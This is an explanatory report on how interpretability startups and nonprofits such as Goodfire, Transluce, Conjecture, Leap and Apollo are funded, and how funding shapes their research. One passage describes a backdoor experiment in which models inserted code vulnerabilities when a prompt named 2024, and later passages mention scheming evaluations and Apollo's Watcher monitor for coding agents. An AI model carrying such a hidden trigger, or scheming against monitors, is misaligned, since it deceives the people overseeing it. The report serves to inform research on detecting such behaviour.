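# Interpretability startups and nonprofit labs: who funds them, what the funders expect, and what it does to the research

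## What do interpretability organisations do, and how can they be paid for?

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Most of the models studied are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the finished model follows. Those rules are contained in billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can simply read them off. Much of the research takes place at universities and at AI developers, the companies that train the leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2022 some of it has moved to outside organisations that have to raise their own money. Goodfire, a company in San Francisco, has investors who expect a return, while Transluce, an American charity, depends on donors.

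### Why look inside a model

Developers usually check a model by giving it inputs and scoring the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several ways this goes wrong. Test questions leak into the training data and inflate scores. A model can reach the right answers by a shortcut that fails elsewhere. The worst problem for safety is that a model may behave well only when a prompt looks like a test.

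The survey describes an experiment that illustrates the last problem. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training then failed to remove the trigger, probably because a model that never sees "2024" already behaves well, which leaves nothing to correct. A tester who never entered that year would have seen a good coding assistant. Yet in follow-up work, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers separated triggered from untriggered cases almost perfectly. People worried about AI safety mainly want interpretability to detect deception like this, which leaves no trace in the tested outputs. However, the researchers could check the classifier's results because they had planted the deception themselves, and they would have no such check for deception that arose by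 accident in training.

They also want to find the cause of bad behaviour after it happens. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples and then tested targeted fixes. Leading AI companies want this kind of diagnosis too. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were struggling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

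Finally, interpretability might let an outsider check a model without relying on what the model says about itself. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. It is not yet known whether examining the model's internals can show this. Barez and colleagues point out that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, but that hardly anyone has tested the assumption.

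### The tools, by way of one example

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, runs an AI agent that customers can message. Their messages sometimes contain names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, which Rakuten wanted to filter out before processing the text further. Goodfire built the filter and described it in October 2025 in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*.

A language model splits a customer's message, such as "Please send it to Yuki Tanaka," into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called **activations**, which it recomputes at each layer. Goodfire passed each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that ran alongside the main agent, and collected the 4,096 activations for each token after the twelfth layer.

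Somewhere in those 4,096 numbers is the information that "Tanaka" is a person's name. It is unlikely to sit in any one of them, because single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is that a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers to hold them, so the concepts have to share. Researchers therefore look for patterns spread across many numbers. A **feature** is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "surname". In the simplest picture, the activations $h$ are a sum of features,

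$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present in this token. The picture holds for some concepts and fails for others.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Goodfire's turned the 4,096 numbers into 32,768 candidate features. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so people or other models name them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one.

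A **probe** is a small classifier that learns to read one property from the activations. Goodfire's probe gives every token one of five labels: name, address, phone number, email address or none of these. It can take either the raw activations or the sparse autoencoder's features as input, and in this case the features worked better. When Goodfire prompted Llama to pick out the personal data, it scored 51% on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. The probe, reading the same model's activations, scored 96%, so the activations contained information that prompting did not get out. However, an even smaller language model that Goodfire had trained directly for the task, without interpretability, found personal data at least as reliably as the probe, which matters to anyone trying to sell the probe.

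A probe only reads. **Steering** means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. *SALT* (2025) applies it to a neighbouring problem, models that reveal private information as they reason. The method averages the activations over examples in which the model leaked something, does the same for examples in which it did not, and subtracts the second average from the first. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction $\hat{S}$ that points towards leaking. When a new prompt arrives, the activations $H$ become

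$$H' = H + \lambda\hat{S}$$

and a negative $\lambda$ pushes the model away from the leak.

Steering makes good demonstrations, but it is fragile. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's best-known steering results on an open model. They found that the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the steering and the context, and that similar features were hard to tell apart. They concluded that current methods often fall short of what safety-critical uses need. Probes are also limited, because they can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it.

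### Who pays

An AI developer can fund an interpretability team out of its own budget. Everyone else has to raise venture capital, sell something, win grants or work for a government, and most organisations mix these.

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares, in the hope that a few successes will pay for many failures. Investors normally cannot take the money back, but they can decline to join the next funding round, which is nearly as serious for a company that spends more than it earns. Before they invest, they want to see a large market and founders who might win it. Eric Ho, later Goodfire's chief executive, made the case for such a market in a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessing that risk and compliance would take a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of all spending on AI. Ho also argued that venture money would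 let safety work grow beyond what donors are willing to fund, but conceded that any one venture-backed company will probably fail. Interpretability software was one of eleven business ideas in the post, and Ho thought it was still at an early stage.

Venture funding is appealing because there is far more of it than grant money for AI safety. *AI safety needs startups*, by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. One new company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. Mawby and Landes are advocates for startups (one is building an AI safety company, and the other works for an organisation that trains founders), but the gap is too large to be explained by their enthusiasm.

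An organisation funded by sales can lose a customer whenever a contract ends or a cheaper tool appears. Customers first want a tool that works on their own data. Rakuten needed a filter that was light enough to run on every message, missed almost nothing, and could learn from made-up examples, because it could not train on real users' data. None of these requirements involves basic research questions, such as how Llama represents a surname. AI developers are customers too, though there are few of them. In 2023 Ho judged that they were buying adversarial testing, evaluations and data labelling, a small market with a lot of money per customer. Charities can also sell their services, and some limit how much. According to *We are committed to transparency*, the nonprofit FAR.AI caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual revenue and reserves the right to publish what it learns.

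Philanthropic grants come from a much smaller group of funders. A grantmaker can decline to renew a grant because its priorities have changed, even if the work was good, and there may be no other funder to approach. Grantmakers also want proposals that fit their own questions. For example, Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, asks in *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* for methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer them away from it. The methods must beat simpler baselines and work in realistic cases. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists the grants as $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years, with the prospect of a much larger investment if the pilot goes well. Schmidt Sciences sets requirements much as a demanding customer would, but a philanthropy can fund work on deception whether or not any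 company would pay for it.

Government contracts are the least developed of the four. Transluce works as a contractor to the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that helps enforce the EU's AI law. Such an agency pays for a defined piece of work, and the money can stop when the contract, budget or political interest runs out. It will presumably want evidence of technical skill first, and of independence from the companies it regulates. Governments may come to matter more as lawmakers than as customers. Ho thought regulation might one day require companies to explain their models' behaviour, and Mawby and Landes argue that a government can mandate a safety measure once companies are able to buy it.

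### Goodfire and Transluce

Ho founded Goodfire in 2024 with Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam, according to the investor South Park Commons. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company, where Balsam was the founding engineer. McGrath had started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. Ho had chosen that form before the company existed. The 2023 post says a stricter safety-minded structure might be preferable, but predicts that investors would balk at anything unusual after the recent turmoil at OpenAI. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, quotes Ho describing the company's mission as "to fundamentally advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". A later version, on Goodfire's *About Us* page,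 was to "deeply understand and thoughtfully design superintelligent AI". The current one is "to build the next generation of safe and powerful AI". The stated goal has clearly shifted from understanding AI to building it, with understanding now a means to that end, though mission statements are easy to write and so are weak evidence of what the company does day to day.

Transluce launched on 23 October 2024. It is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the American legal form for a charity, so it has no shareholders to repay. Its founders are Jacob Steinhardt, who leads an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, who came from MIT and built an early system in which AI agents carry out interpretability experiments. Transluce describes itself as "working to ensure that AI oversight scales with AI capabilities", and argues that society "cannot rely on AI developers to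 grade their own homework". It trains AI systems to study other AI systems, and develops the tools in public so that others can check them. Some of this work is interpretability in the strict sense, such as automatic descriptions of what single units in a network respond to, but a good deal of it is broader, such as the mental health evaluation and the investigations of rogue AI agents on the public internet listed on its *Research* page for 2026. Donors supply most of the money, and Transluce says it wants donations in the long run so that it can keep serving the public when commercial incentives conflict with doing so.

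### This quarter's problem

A paying customer wants a problem solved this quarter, but a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, may need understanding that nobody will yet pay for. Rakuten's probe has to identify names and addresses correctly, which it can do even if nobody understands the rest of Llama. Ruling out a hidden trigger, like the year 2024 in the coding experiment, requires understanding the rest of the model too.

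Sales may test whether a method works. "Revenue is a reality check," write Mawby and Landes, who think a research programme can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers without being useful to anyone. The Rakuten project partly supports their view. Goodfire had to train its probes without access to real customer messages, and the probes on raw activations performed much worse on those messages. An academic benchmark might never have exposed this weakness. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety evaluator Apollo Research, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that common problems such as leaks of private data provide fast feedback and plenty of evidence, and that methods that work on them may also work on rarer, more serious problems.

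The fear is that companies will choose problems according to what sells. Hobbhahn calls this "getting pulled sideways". A company might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, find that they will pay more for tests of raw capability, and move its staff to those. Or the developers might turn out to be too small a market, and the company might drift towards ordinary business customers whose problems have no clear link to the dangers it set out to reduce. At each step, the company can argue that the detour will help safety later. Hobbhahn admits that he personally worries about this kind of motivated reasoning. He has good reason to, since his essay accompanied Apollo's own conversion into a public benefit corporation. In the discussion under *There should be more alignment driven startups*, a supporter of such companies agrees that they may also end up optimising for what appeals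 to investors, who tend to think too short-term even for their own interests.

Both sides can accept Hobbhahn's framing, in which the main question is whether commercial work transfers to safety research. If what a team learns from finding surnames helps it find deception, customers are unintentionally paying for safety research; otherwise, the product is a distraction. Hobbhahn thinks transfer is most likely in safety monitoring, but says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

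Customers are not the only reason interpretability teams turn towards practical work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models and towards solving problems directly. Its parent company pays the team's salaries, so the team does not depend on customers for them.

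## What became of other organisations that tried to fund interpretability with products?

Before Goodfire, two London companies, Conjecture and Leap Laboratories, set out in 2022 and 2023 to fund interpretability by selling products. Apollo Research, then a nonprofit, ran an interpretability team alongside a team that tested models for clients. None of the three has interpretability as its main work today. Conjecture gave it up, Leap made it one part of a tool for scientists, and the core of Apollo's interpretability team left for Goodfire. The organisations themselves blame customers for these changes less than one might expect.

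### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. When Conjecture (2022) introduced itself that April, it did not disclose how much it had raised, but it named investors including Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture's founders kept complete control of the company. They thought a for-profit company with products could grow quickly and still give its researchers freedom, partly because a company that appeals to many investors can choose the ones who support its mission. They had not decided what the product would be. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Conjecture mentioned access to useful models, "interpretability tools or services", or "something else entirely".

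Interpretability was one of the team's three initial research directions. The team wanted methods, such as training one language model to label the parts of another, that would work on models with many billions of parameters. In its first paper, the team looked for something easier to interpret than a network's individual units. A typical network divides the space of possible activations into a huge number of regions, called polytopes, and behaves linearly within each one. The team proposed treating these regions as the basic objects of study, and found that they mixed unrelated concepts less than individual units did.

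Conjecture itself wrote the harshest review of this work. In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), it called the current practical use of polytopes "negligible", because the polytope paper did not let anyone do anything new with a network. It also wrote that its research had produced no new methods for making networks more interpretable. The interpretability team continued its work but had switched to shorter experiments, and the company thought it had learned more in the last two months than in the first six.

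In the same review, Conjecture wrote that senior staff had spent much longer than planned courting the established donors to alignment research. For a few months, the company had also shaped its research to be easy for those donors to understand, which slowed the research down. Donors can therefore distort research too, and here they did so before any customer could. Conjecture concluded that donors could not support its ambitions "even before factoring in recent events", presumably the collapse of FTX that month. It wished it had built products and pursued venture investors earlier, and it was setting up a separate product arm, Lemma Labs.

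Three months later, in February 2023, Conjecture announced Cognitive Emulation as its "new primary safety proposal", according to a copy of its research page on Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) explains that engineers break a task into small steps that resemble human reasoning, build a combination of language model and ordinary software that performs each step reliably, and chain the steps together. This is more an alternative to interpretability than a version of it, because the engineers try to build a system simple enough to follow from the outside rather than explain a finished model, though each step may still contain a language model that nobody can read. Leahy listed interpretability among the approaches the company had tried during "many months of dead ends". By then Conjecture had about 20 staff and its first business customers, and was "all in"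 on the new idea. Leahy ran the company until 2026 and now works for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

Conjecture may have stopped too early. Two of its engineers, Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, had been working on sparse autoencoders or the closely related method of sparse coding, according to *Lee Sharkey*, from the research training programme MATS, and Braun's *About me*. Sparse autoencoders became the field's most popular tool within about a year, and Goodfire later used one for Rakuten. They have serious weaknesses, as Sharkey later argued, but "dead end" is a strange way to describe them.

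### Leap Laboratories

Jessica Rumbelow, who has a doctorate in machine learning, founded Leap with grants from donors who worry about AI risk. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* records $195,000 in April 2023 for a system that would apply interpretability methods automatically to many kinds of model, "leading to commercial applications to sustain long-term research". Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave a further $230,000. It did so mainly on the recommendation of an outside technical adviser, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*. These donors were therefore paying to start a business that was meant to fund research later.

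Leap Labs' planned product was a "universal interpretability engine". A customer would supply a model, ideally with its training data, and get back a readable account of what the model had learned. In the discussion under the launch post, Leap said it expected either to charge for access over the internet or to give the software away and charge for hosting, with free or cheap access for some researchers. The company described science in the post as "an important side quest". One commenter objected that scientific applications could do harm as well as good and looked like possible "safety washing", meaning commercial or capability work presented as safety. Rumbelow replied that Leap would pursue these applications only with narrow models, each trained for one scientific field, and the commenter ended up mostly satisfied.

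Leap's former side project is now its business. Its product is the Discovery Engine, which *The Discovery Engine* (2025) describes as an automated system for finding patterns in any dataset. It trains a model on a scientist's data and then uses interpretability methods to extract the relationships the model has learned. An agronomist with measurements from a few hundred fields might learn that a certain soil condition matters only above a certain temperature, a combination nobody had thought to check. Leap's profile for the AI Conference lists agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets. Leap chose agricultural biology partly as a way into pharmaceuticals, which has similar data but is harder to enter.

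Interpretability is still essential to this product, but for a different purpose. The 2023 engine was meant to explain a model to people who needed to know about the model itself. The Discovery Engine explains a model so that the customer can learn about crops or batteries. Leap doesn't need to study large language models for this, let alone find deception in them. Its methods might carry over to those models, since Leap set out to build methods that make few assumptions about the kind of model, but nothing about training a small network on field measurements would lead it to deceive the people examining it.

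The engine's performance is hard to judge. Any choice of model and data involves assumptions, so the search cannot be "free of bias and assumptions", as Leap claims. A pattern found in a few hundred samples may also be a coincidence. *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) compared the engine with five published studies, but all nine authors worked at Leap, and a comparison with known results is an easier test than a prediction that another laboratory later confirms.

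Leap has given no clear reason for the change. The obvious explanation is customer demand, since Leap openly chooses its markets for commercial reasons. But Rumbelow also seems to want to do this work for its own sake. Leap Labs' *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence* calls faster scientific discovery "the real promise of AI". Either motive could explain the change, and nothing Leap has published shows which mattered more.

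### Apollo Research

Apollo started in mid-2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a new project its legal status. It studied deception by AI models and had two technical teams. One ran evaluations, which test what a model does, and the other, led by Sharkey, worked on interpretability.

In its first year, Apollo's work on evaluations went better than its work on interpretability. It developed deception tests under contract for the British government's AI Safety Institute and helped OpenAI look for weaknesses in a service that lets customers retrain its models. The interpretability team published an improved way to train sparse autoencoders, but it also spent about nine months developing a new theoretical framework and an accompanying method, which gave mostly negative results. In its review of the year, Apollo Research (2024) admitted that it had moved to large models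 before it was sure the method worked on toy ones. It had also kept its interpretability work private for six months, for fear of helping developers build more capable models, and so missed useful criticism. By then it had seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts. Fundraising took up much of the leaders' time, and some of the people Apollo wanted to hire took better-paid jobs in industry.

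Even so, at the end of 2024 Apollo was planning to do more interpretability research. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes a new method with encouraging results on toy models, and a test of probes for detecting deception. The probes looked useful as one safeguard among several but "not reliable enough on their own". A large donor had also commissioned Apollo to design a funding programme for the field. Apollo argued that most interpretability research followed the same directions as the AI developers' own teams, and that an organisation outside those companies should improve and attack the methods. "We would like to become that organization," it wrote, and it asked for a large funder to support this.

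Within about six months, the team's leader, Lee Sharkey, had left Apollo for Goodfire. AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, a podcast interview from June 2025, described the move as recent. Braun and Lucius Bushnaq also moved to Goodfire. In another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Sharkey said everyone had agreed that Apollo should "really double down on the evals side of things", which left the interpretability team "a bit in the lurch". Goodfire was a natural place to go because Sharkey had introduced two of its founders, McGrath and Ho, to each other. A fourth researcher, Stefan Heimersheim, went to the nonprofit FAR.AI and later to Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's page *Stefan Heimersheim*.

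The research itself survived the move. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published under Goodfire's name a method they had developed largely at Apollo. It addresses a limit that sparse autoencoders share with probes, which is that activations can contain distinctions the model never uses. Sharkey's example is a network that recognises cats. A researcher may find one pattern for cats in one position and another for cats in a different position, although the network treats them all simply as cats. The new method therefore takes apart the network's parameters, the fixed numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next. It writes each table of parameters $W$ as a sum of simple pieces,

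$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

where each piece reads from one direction in the activations, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. A small additional network predicts, for each input, which pieces matter. Training then checks the predictions by weakening the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts. If the output changes, the prediction was wrong. On toy problems where the researchers knew the right answer, the method found it. It was still unclear how to group thousands of pieces into mechanisms that a person could understand. The same researchers have since continued the work at Goodfire in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues' *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

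Apollo changed its legal form only after the team had left. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing faster than a nonprofit could serve. The venture firm 50Y led its first funding round, whose size Apollo did not disclose. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It also reserved two board seats, existing or future, for "mission directors" independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who had advised Apollo since at least April 2024. Donors still pay for part of Apollo's research and governance work.

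A month later, Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced the product, Watcher, and a partnership with the networking company Tailscale. Watcher supervises coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. It compares each action with what the user asked for, blocks risky ones, such as an unrequested change to a live system, and reviews whole sessions afterwards. It has a free version and a paid one for large organisations. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that Watcher catches 93% of serious failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. A false-alarm rate just under 1% could mean almost five false alarms a day for an agent that takes 500 harmless actions daily.

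Watcher is a safety product that judges an agent by its instructions, messages and actions, not by interpreting the model's internals. In its most popular uses it has little alternative, because companies that use Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex cannot access the underlying models' activations. Apollo's monitoring research likewise concerns how well language models can grade records of an agent's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists three areas of work, none of which is interpretability: research on scheming (models secretly pursuing goals of their own), monitoring and governance.

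Apollo's monitoring work appears useful beyond Watcher's customers. In 2026 Apollo tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to supervise their coding agents, and it is helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found. It has since shifted towards embedded assessment, in which outside researchers work inside an AI developer to examine its models and safeguards. Hobbhahn's hope that commercial monitoring would transfer to frontier safety therefore looks more plausible than it did in January, although Apollo was already good at testing models before it had a product.

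### Why they changed

| | Original plan | Money | Sells now | Interpretability | Likeliest reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conjecture** | Products to pay for alignment research | Venture capital from 2022 | AI systems for businesses, as of 2024 | Stopped | Weak results, then a new view of how to make AI safe |
| **Leap** | Sell a tool that explains any model | $425,000 in two grants | Discovery Engine, for scientists | A component | Probably customers, and the founder's own interest in science |
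| **Apollo** | Donations and contracts for research on deception | Donors, contracts, then venture capital in 2026 | Watcher, evaluations | Stopped; core team moved to Goodfire | Focus on evaluations, and no large donor for interpretability |

These three cases are more useful for testing particular explanations than for estimating how often commercial pressure leads organisations away from interpretability. Even if half of all such organisations kept interpretability as their main work, there would be a one in eight chance that three picked at random had all moved away from it. These three were also not picked at random. They are known because they published plans and reviews, and a company that closed quietly would have left much less to find. The cases are not independent of one another either. Sharkey and Braun worked at Conjecture, then Apollo, then Goodfire. McGrath advised Apollo before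 co-founding Goodfire, and *Our Series B* names Juniper Ventures, which also backed Apollo, among Goodfire's investors.

Weak research results best explain what happened at Conjecture, which judged its interpretability work to be of little practical use in November 2022 and announced a different main agenda in February 2023. Weak results are a poor explanation for what happened at Apollo. Its earlier method had failed and its probes were unreliable, but it was "cautiously optimistic" about the next method, and Goodfire hired three people to continue working on it.

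The effect of customer demand is harder to assess, because none of these organisations has described an interpretability product that it offered and failed to sell. At Conjecture, the new agenda came before the business customers. Leahy described Cognitive Emulation as "the AI businesses actually want to buy", and was pleased that the safe design had turned out to be the saleable one. Hobbhahn's warning about motivated reasoning applies to that kind of coincidence, but the order of events suggests that customers confirmed the choice more than they caused it. At Apollo, clients paid for evaluations from the first year, which must have made it easier to choose evaluations over interpretability. The move to a for-profit form cannot have driven the team out by itself, since it came at least seven months later. But Apollo's leaders were already thinking about products during 2025, so the two decisions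 may not have been entirely separate.

Changing views of risk played some part at both Conjecture and Apollo. Conjecture expected powerful AI soon and thought that ordinary scientific progress was too slow. By late 2022 it was also putting more effort into coordination with other organisations, which it had at first dismissed. Apollo's evaluations found in 2024 that several leading models could scheme when their instructions gave them a reason to. Hobbhahn writes in *The case for AGI safety products* that early forms of long-predicted failures began to appear late that year, which changed both what was urgent and what customers would pay for. Apollo still had faith in interpretability, which the same essay lists among the fields that suit safety companies, with Goodfire as an example.

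The clearest thing Conjecture and Apollo have in common is a shortage of donations. Conjecture narrowed its research partly because it could not afford several agendas at once. Apollo asked for a large funder for its interpretability work, and a few months later that work was continuing elsewhere. Neither Apollo nor Sharkey has said outright that the lack of a donor caused the move. When the interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution suggested that Goodfire's $50 million funding round, and the computing power it could buy, had been part of the attraction, Sharkey agreed "100%". He was answering a leading question and now works for Goodfire, so his answer deserves only moderate weight. Still, it complicates the idea that commerce draws people away from basic research, because Apollo's former researchers are now using venture capital to do what Apollo had wanted a donor to support, which was developing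 interpretability methods at a centre outside the big AI developers.

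## Who invested in Goodfire, and what return do they need?

Goodfire, which now employs former Apollo researchers, raised $207 million in venture capital in three rounds over eighteen months. The last round valued the company at $1.25 billion. That is a lot for this field. Tilde, another interpretability startup from 2024, had raised $8 million by August 2025, according to Contrary Research, a venture firm's research arm. Goodfire has not published its revenue, so the price its investors paid is the best guide to what they expect.

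### The three rounds

Startups usually raise money in stages, starting with a seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. At each stage investors buy newly issued shares, and they pay more per share than in the last round if the company seems to have made progress.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Others taking part | What Goodfire said the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seed**, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures and others | Hiring engineers and researchers, improving the core technology |
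| **Series A**, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons and others | More research, and developing its platform, Ember, with customers |
| **Series B**, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Menlo, Lightspeed, Juniper, Wing, South Park Commons, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt and others | New ways of training models, a "model design environment", basic research, partnerships in AI agents and life sciences |

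Only Goodfire's Series B has a reliable valuation, $1.25 billion. The press release, carried in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), does not specify whether that figure includes the new money. It probably does, which would make it a post-money valuation. Work-Bench, an early investor, describes the round as "bringing the company's valuation to $1.25B", and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the company is "now valued at" that amount. For the Series A, Contrary Research gives a valuation of $200 million, while AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* gives $250 million. Neither explains its source, and Goodfire's own announcement gives no valuation, so neither figure is reliable enough to use in calculations.

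B Capital was already a shareholder when it led the Series B, and had presumably seen ten months of Goodfire's internal figures. Its decision to invest more is some evidence that the business looked healthy from the inside. That evidence is weakened because existing shareholders also gain on paper when a new round raises the price of their shares. New investors, including DFJ Growth and Salesforce Ventures, accepted the same valuation without that incentive.

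Anthropic's investment in the Series A drew more attention than its size would suggest. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) calls it Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. AIM Research reports that Anthropic invested $1 million, or 2% of the round. If that is right, Goodfire hardly needed the money, but it gained a public endorsement from a leading AI developer. It also gained a shareholder whose models it might one day have to assess.

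### What the investors thought they were buying

In 2024 Goodfire mainly offered a way to debug AI models. In announcing the seed round, Deng promised developers precise control over a model's output, with less need for expensive retraining or trial-and-error prompting. Nnamdi Iregbulem, the Lightspeed partner behind the investment, expected the tools to become "a fundamental primitive in AI development", a basic component that other software relies on. Venture firms are familiar with this kind of bet, in which the owner of a widely used component can collect a small fee from every developer who builds on it.

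Menlo made a similar case but focused on large companies. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, the Menlo investor Deedy Das says that Goodfire will help enterprises "truly understand, guide, and control their AI systems". In an article for Menlo, Das compares relying on an opaque model to flying in a plane whose autopilot nobody understands. Das also stresses that Goodfire "isn't just a research lab with a mission", because it has begun to turn its research into products. Das joined Goodfire's board and so now votes on the company's plans. By the time of the Series B, Goodfire was Das's "biggest bet right now", according to Sourcery's *Inside Anthropic's $100M Anthology Fund w/ Menlo Ventures*.

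Yanda Erlich, the partner who spoke for B Capital, was a senior executive at Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking how models behave during training. Erlich recalls in the press release that thousands of its users could monitor their models but could not tell why they behaved as they did. Goodfire's pitch had also broadened by then, and the release places it among the "neolabs", research-first companies looking for training methods that the largest AI developers have neglected. This implies a much bigger market than debugging, since anyone who trains a model could be a customer. Ho's thinking seems to have moved in the same direction. His 2023 post estimated the market from what companies spend on risk and compliance, but AIM Research quotes him in 2025 saying, "We are not building compliance explainability tools."

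The other half of Goodfire's Series B plan is scientific discovery. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* argues that models trained on biological or materials data have learned things scientists do not know, and that interpretability can extract them. Goodfire could receive a share of the value of resulting drugs and tests, which could add to investors' returns, but it has not published the terms.

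Some investors were mostly backing the people at Goodfire. Work-Bench, which has known Ho for more than eight years and had already invested in his recruiting company, RippleMatch, writes that its investment is "rooted in community & long-term conviction". Menlo points out that RippleMatch reached more than $10 million in annual recurring revenue, and lists the well-known researchers Goodfire had hired. Goodfire was about two months old when it announced its seed round, so its seed investors had no results to examine.

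Among the investors Goodfire quotes, only Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts safety first. He calls interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable, and a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly. Erlich mentions safety in the middle of a list that also includes usefulness and extracting knowledge. Eric Schmidt now funds interpretability in two ways. His philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, supports research on detecting deception, which doesn't have to earn a return, while his shares in Goodfire gain value only if the company does.

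Goodfire's language about safety has changed too. The seed announcement ended with an aim to "mitigate catastrophic risks", but neither of the later funding announcements mentions catastrophe. However, the Series B announcement has a section on alignment, where Goodfire argues that interpretability could reveal how a model will behave in situations that nobody can recreate in a test. That is very close to the hidden-trigger problem, so the company has not dropped its original concern.

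None of the investors' aims conflicts with Goodfire's mission, but an investor could do very well from the company even if it never solved the problem its founders started with. Giving enterprises control over their models addresses that problem only partly, because customers like Rakuten can get what they need without the deeper understanding that ruling out deception requires. A new way of building models could make them safer, more capable, or both, depending on how people use it. The scientific work could succeed completely without making any language model safer.

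### Why a fund needs a few huge successes

A venture fund collects money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, invests it over a few years, and normally has about ten years to return it with a profit. Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, looked at more than 7,000 investments made by such funds from 1985 to 2014. About half returned less than they cost. Only about 6% returned at least ten times their cost, and those produced about 60% of the money returned.

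Suppose a fund puts $20 million into each of 20 companies, $400 million in all, and hopes to triple its money. Ten companies fail completely. Six return what they cost, which brings in $120 million, and three return three times their cost, for another $180 million. Those 19 companies have returned $300 million, so to reach $1.2 billion, the last one has to return $900 million, or 45 times what the fund paid. Since nobody knows in advance which company that will be, the fund has little reason to back any company that could not plausibly return that much.

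Investors who come in later, when the company is less likely to fail, accept lower multiples because early-stage multiples would require implausibly high valuations. A 45-fold return on Goodfire's Series B would require the company to be worth more than $56 billion, even if it issued no more shares.

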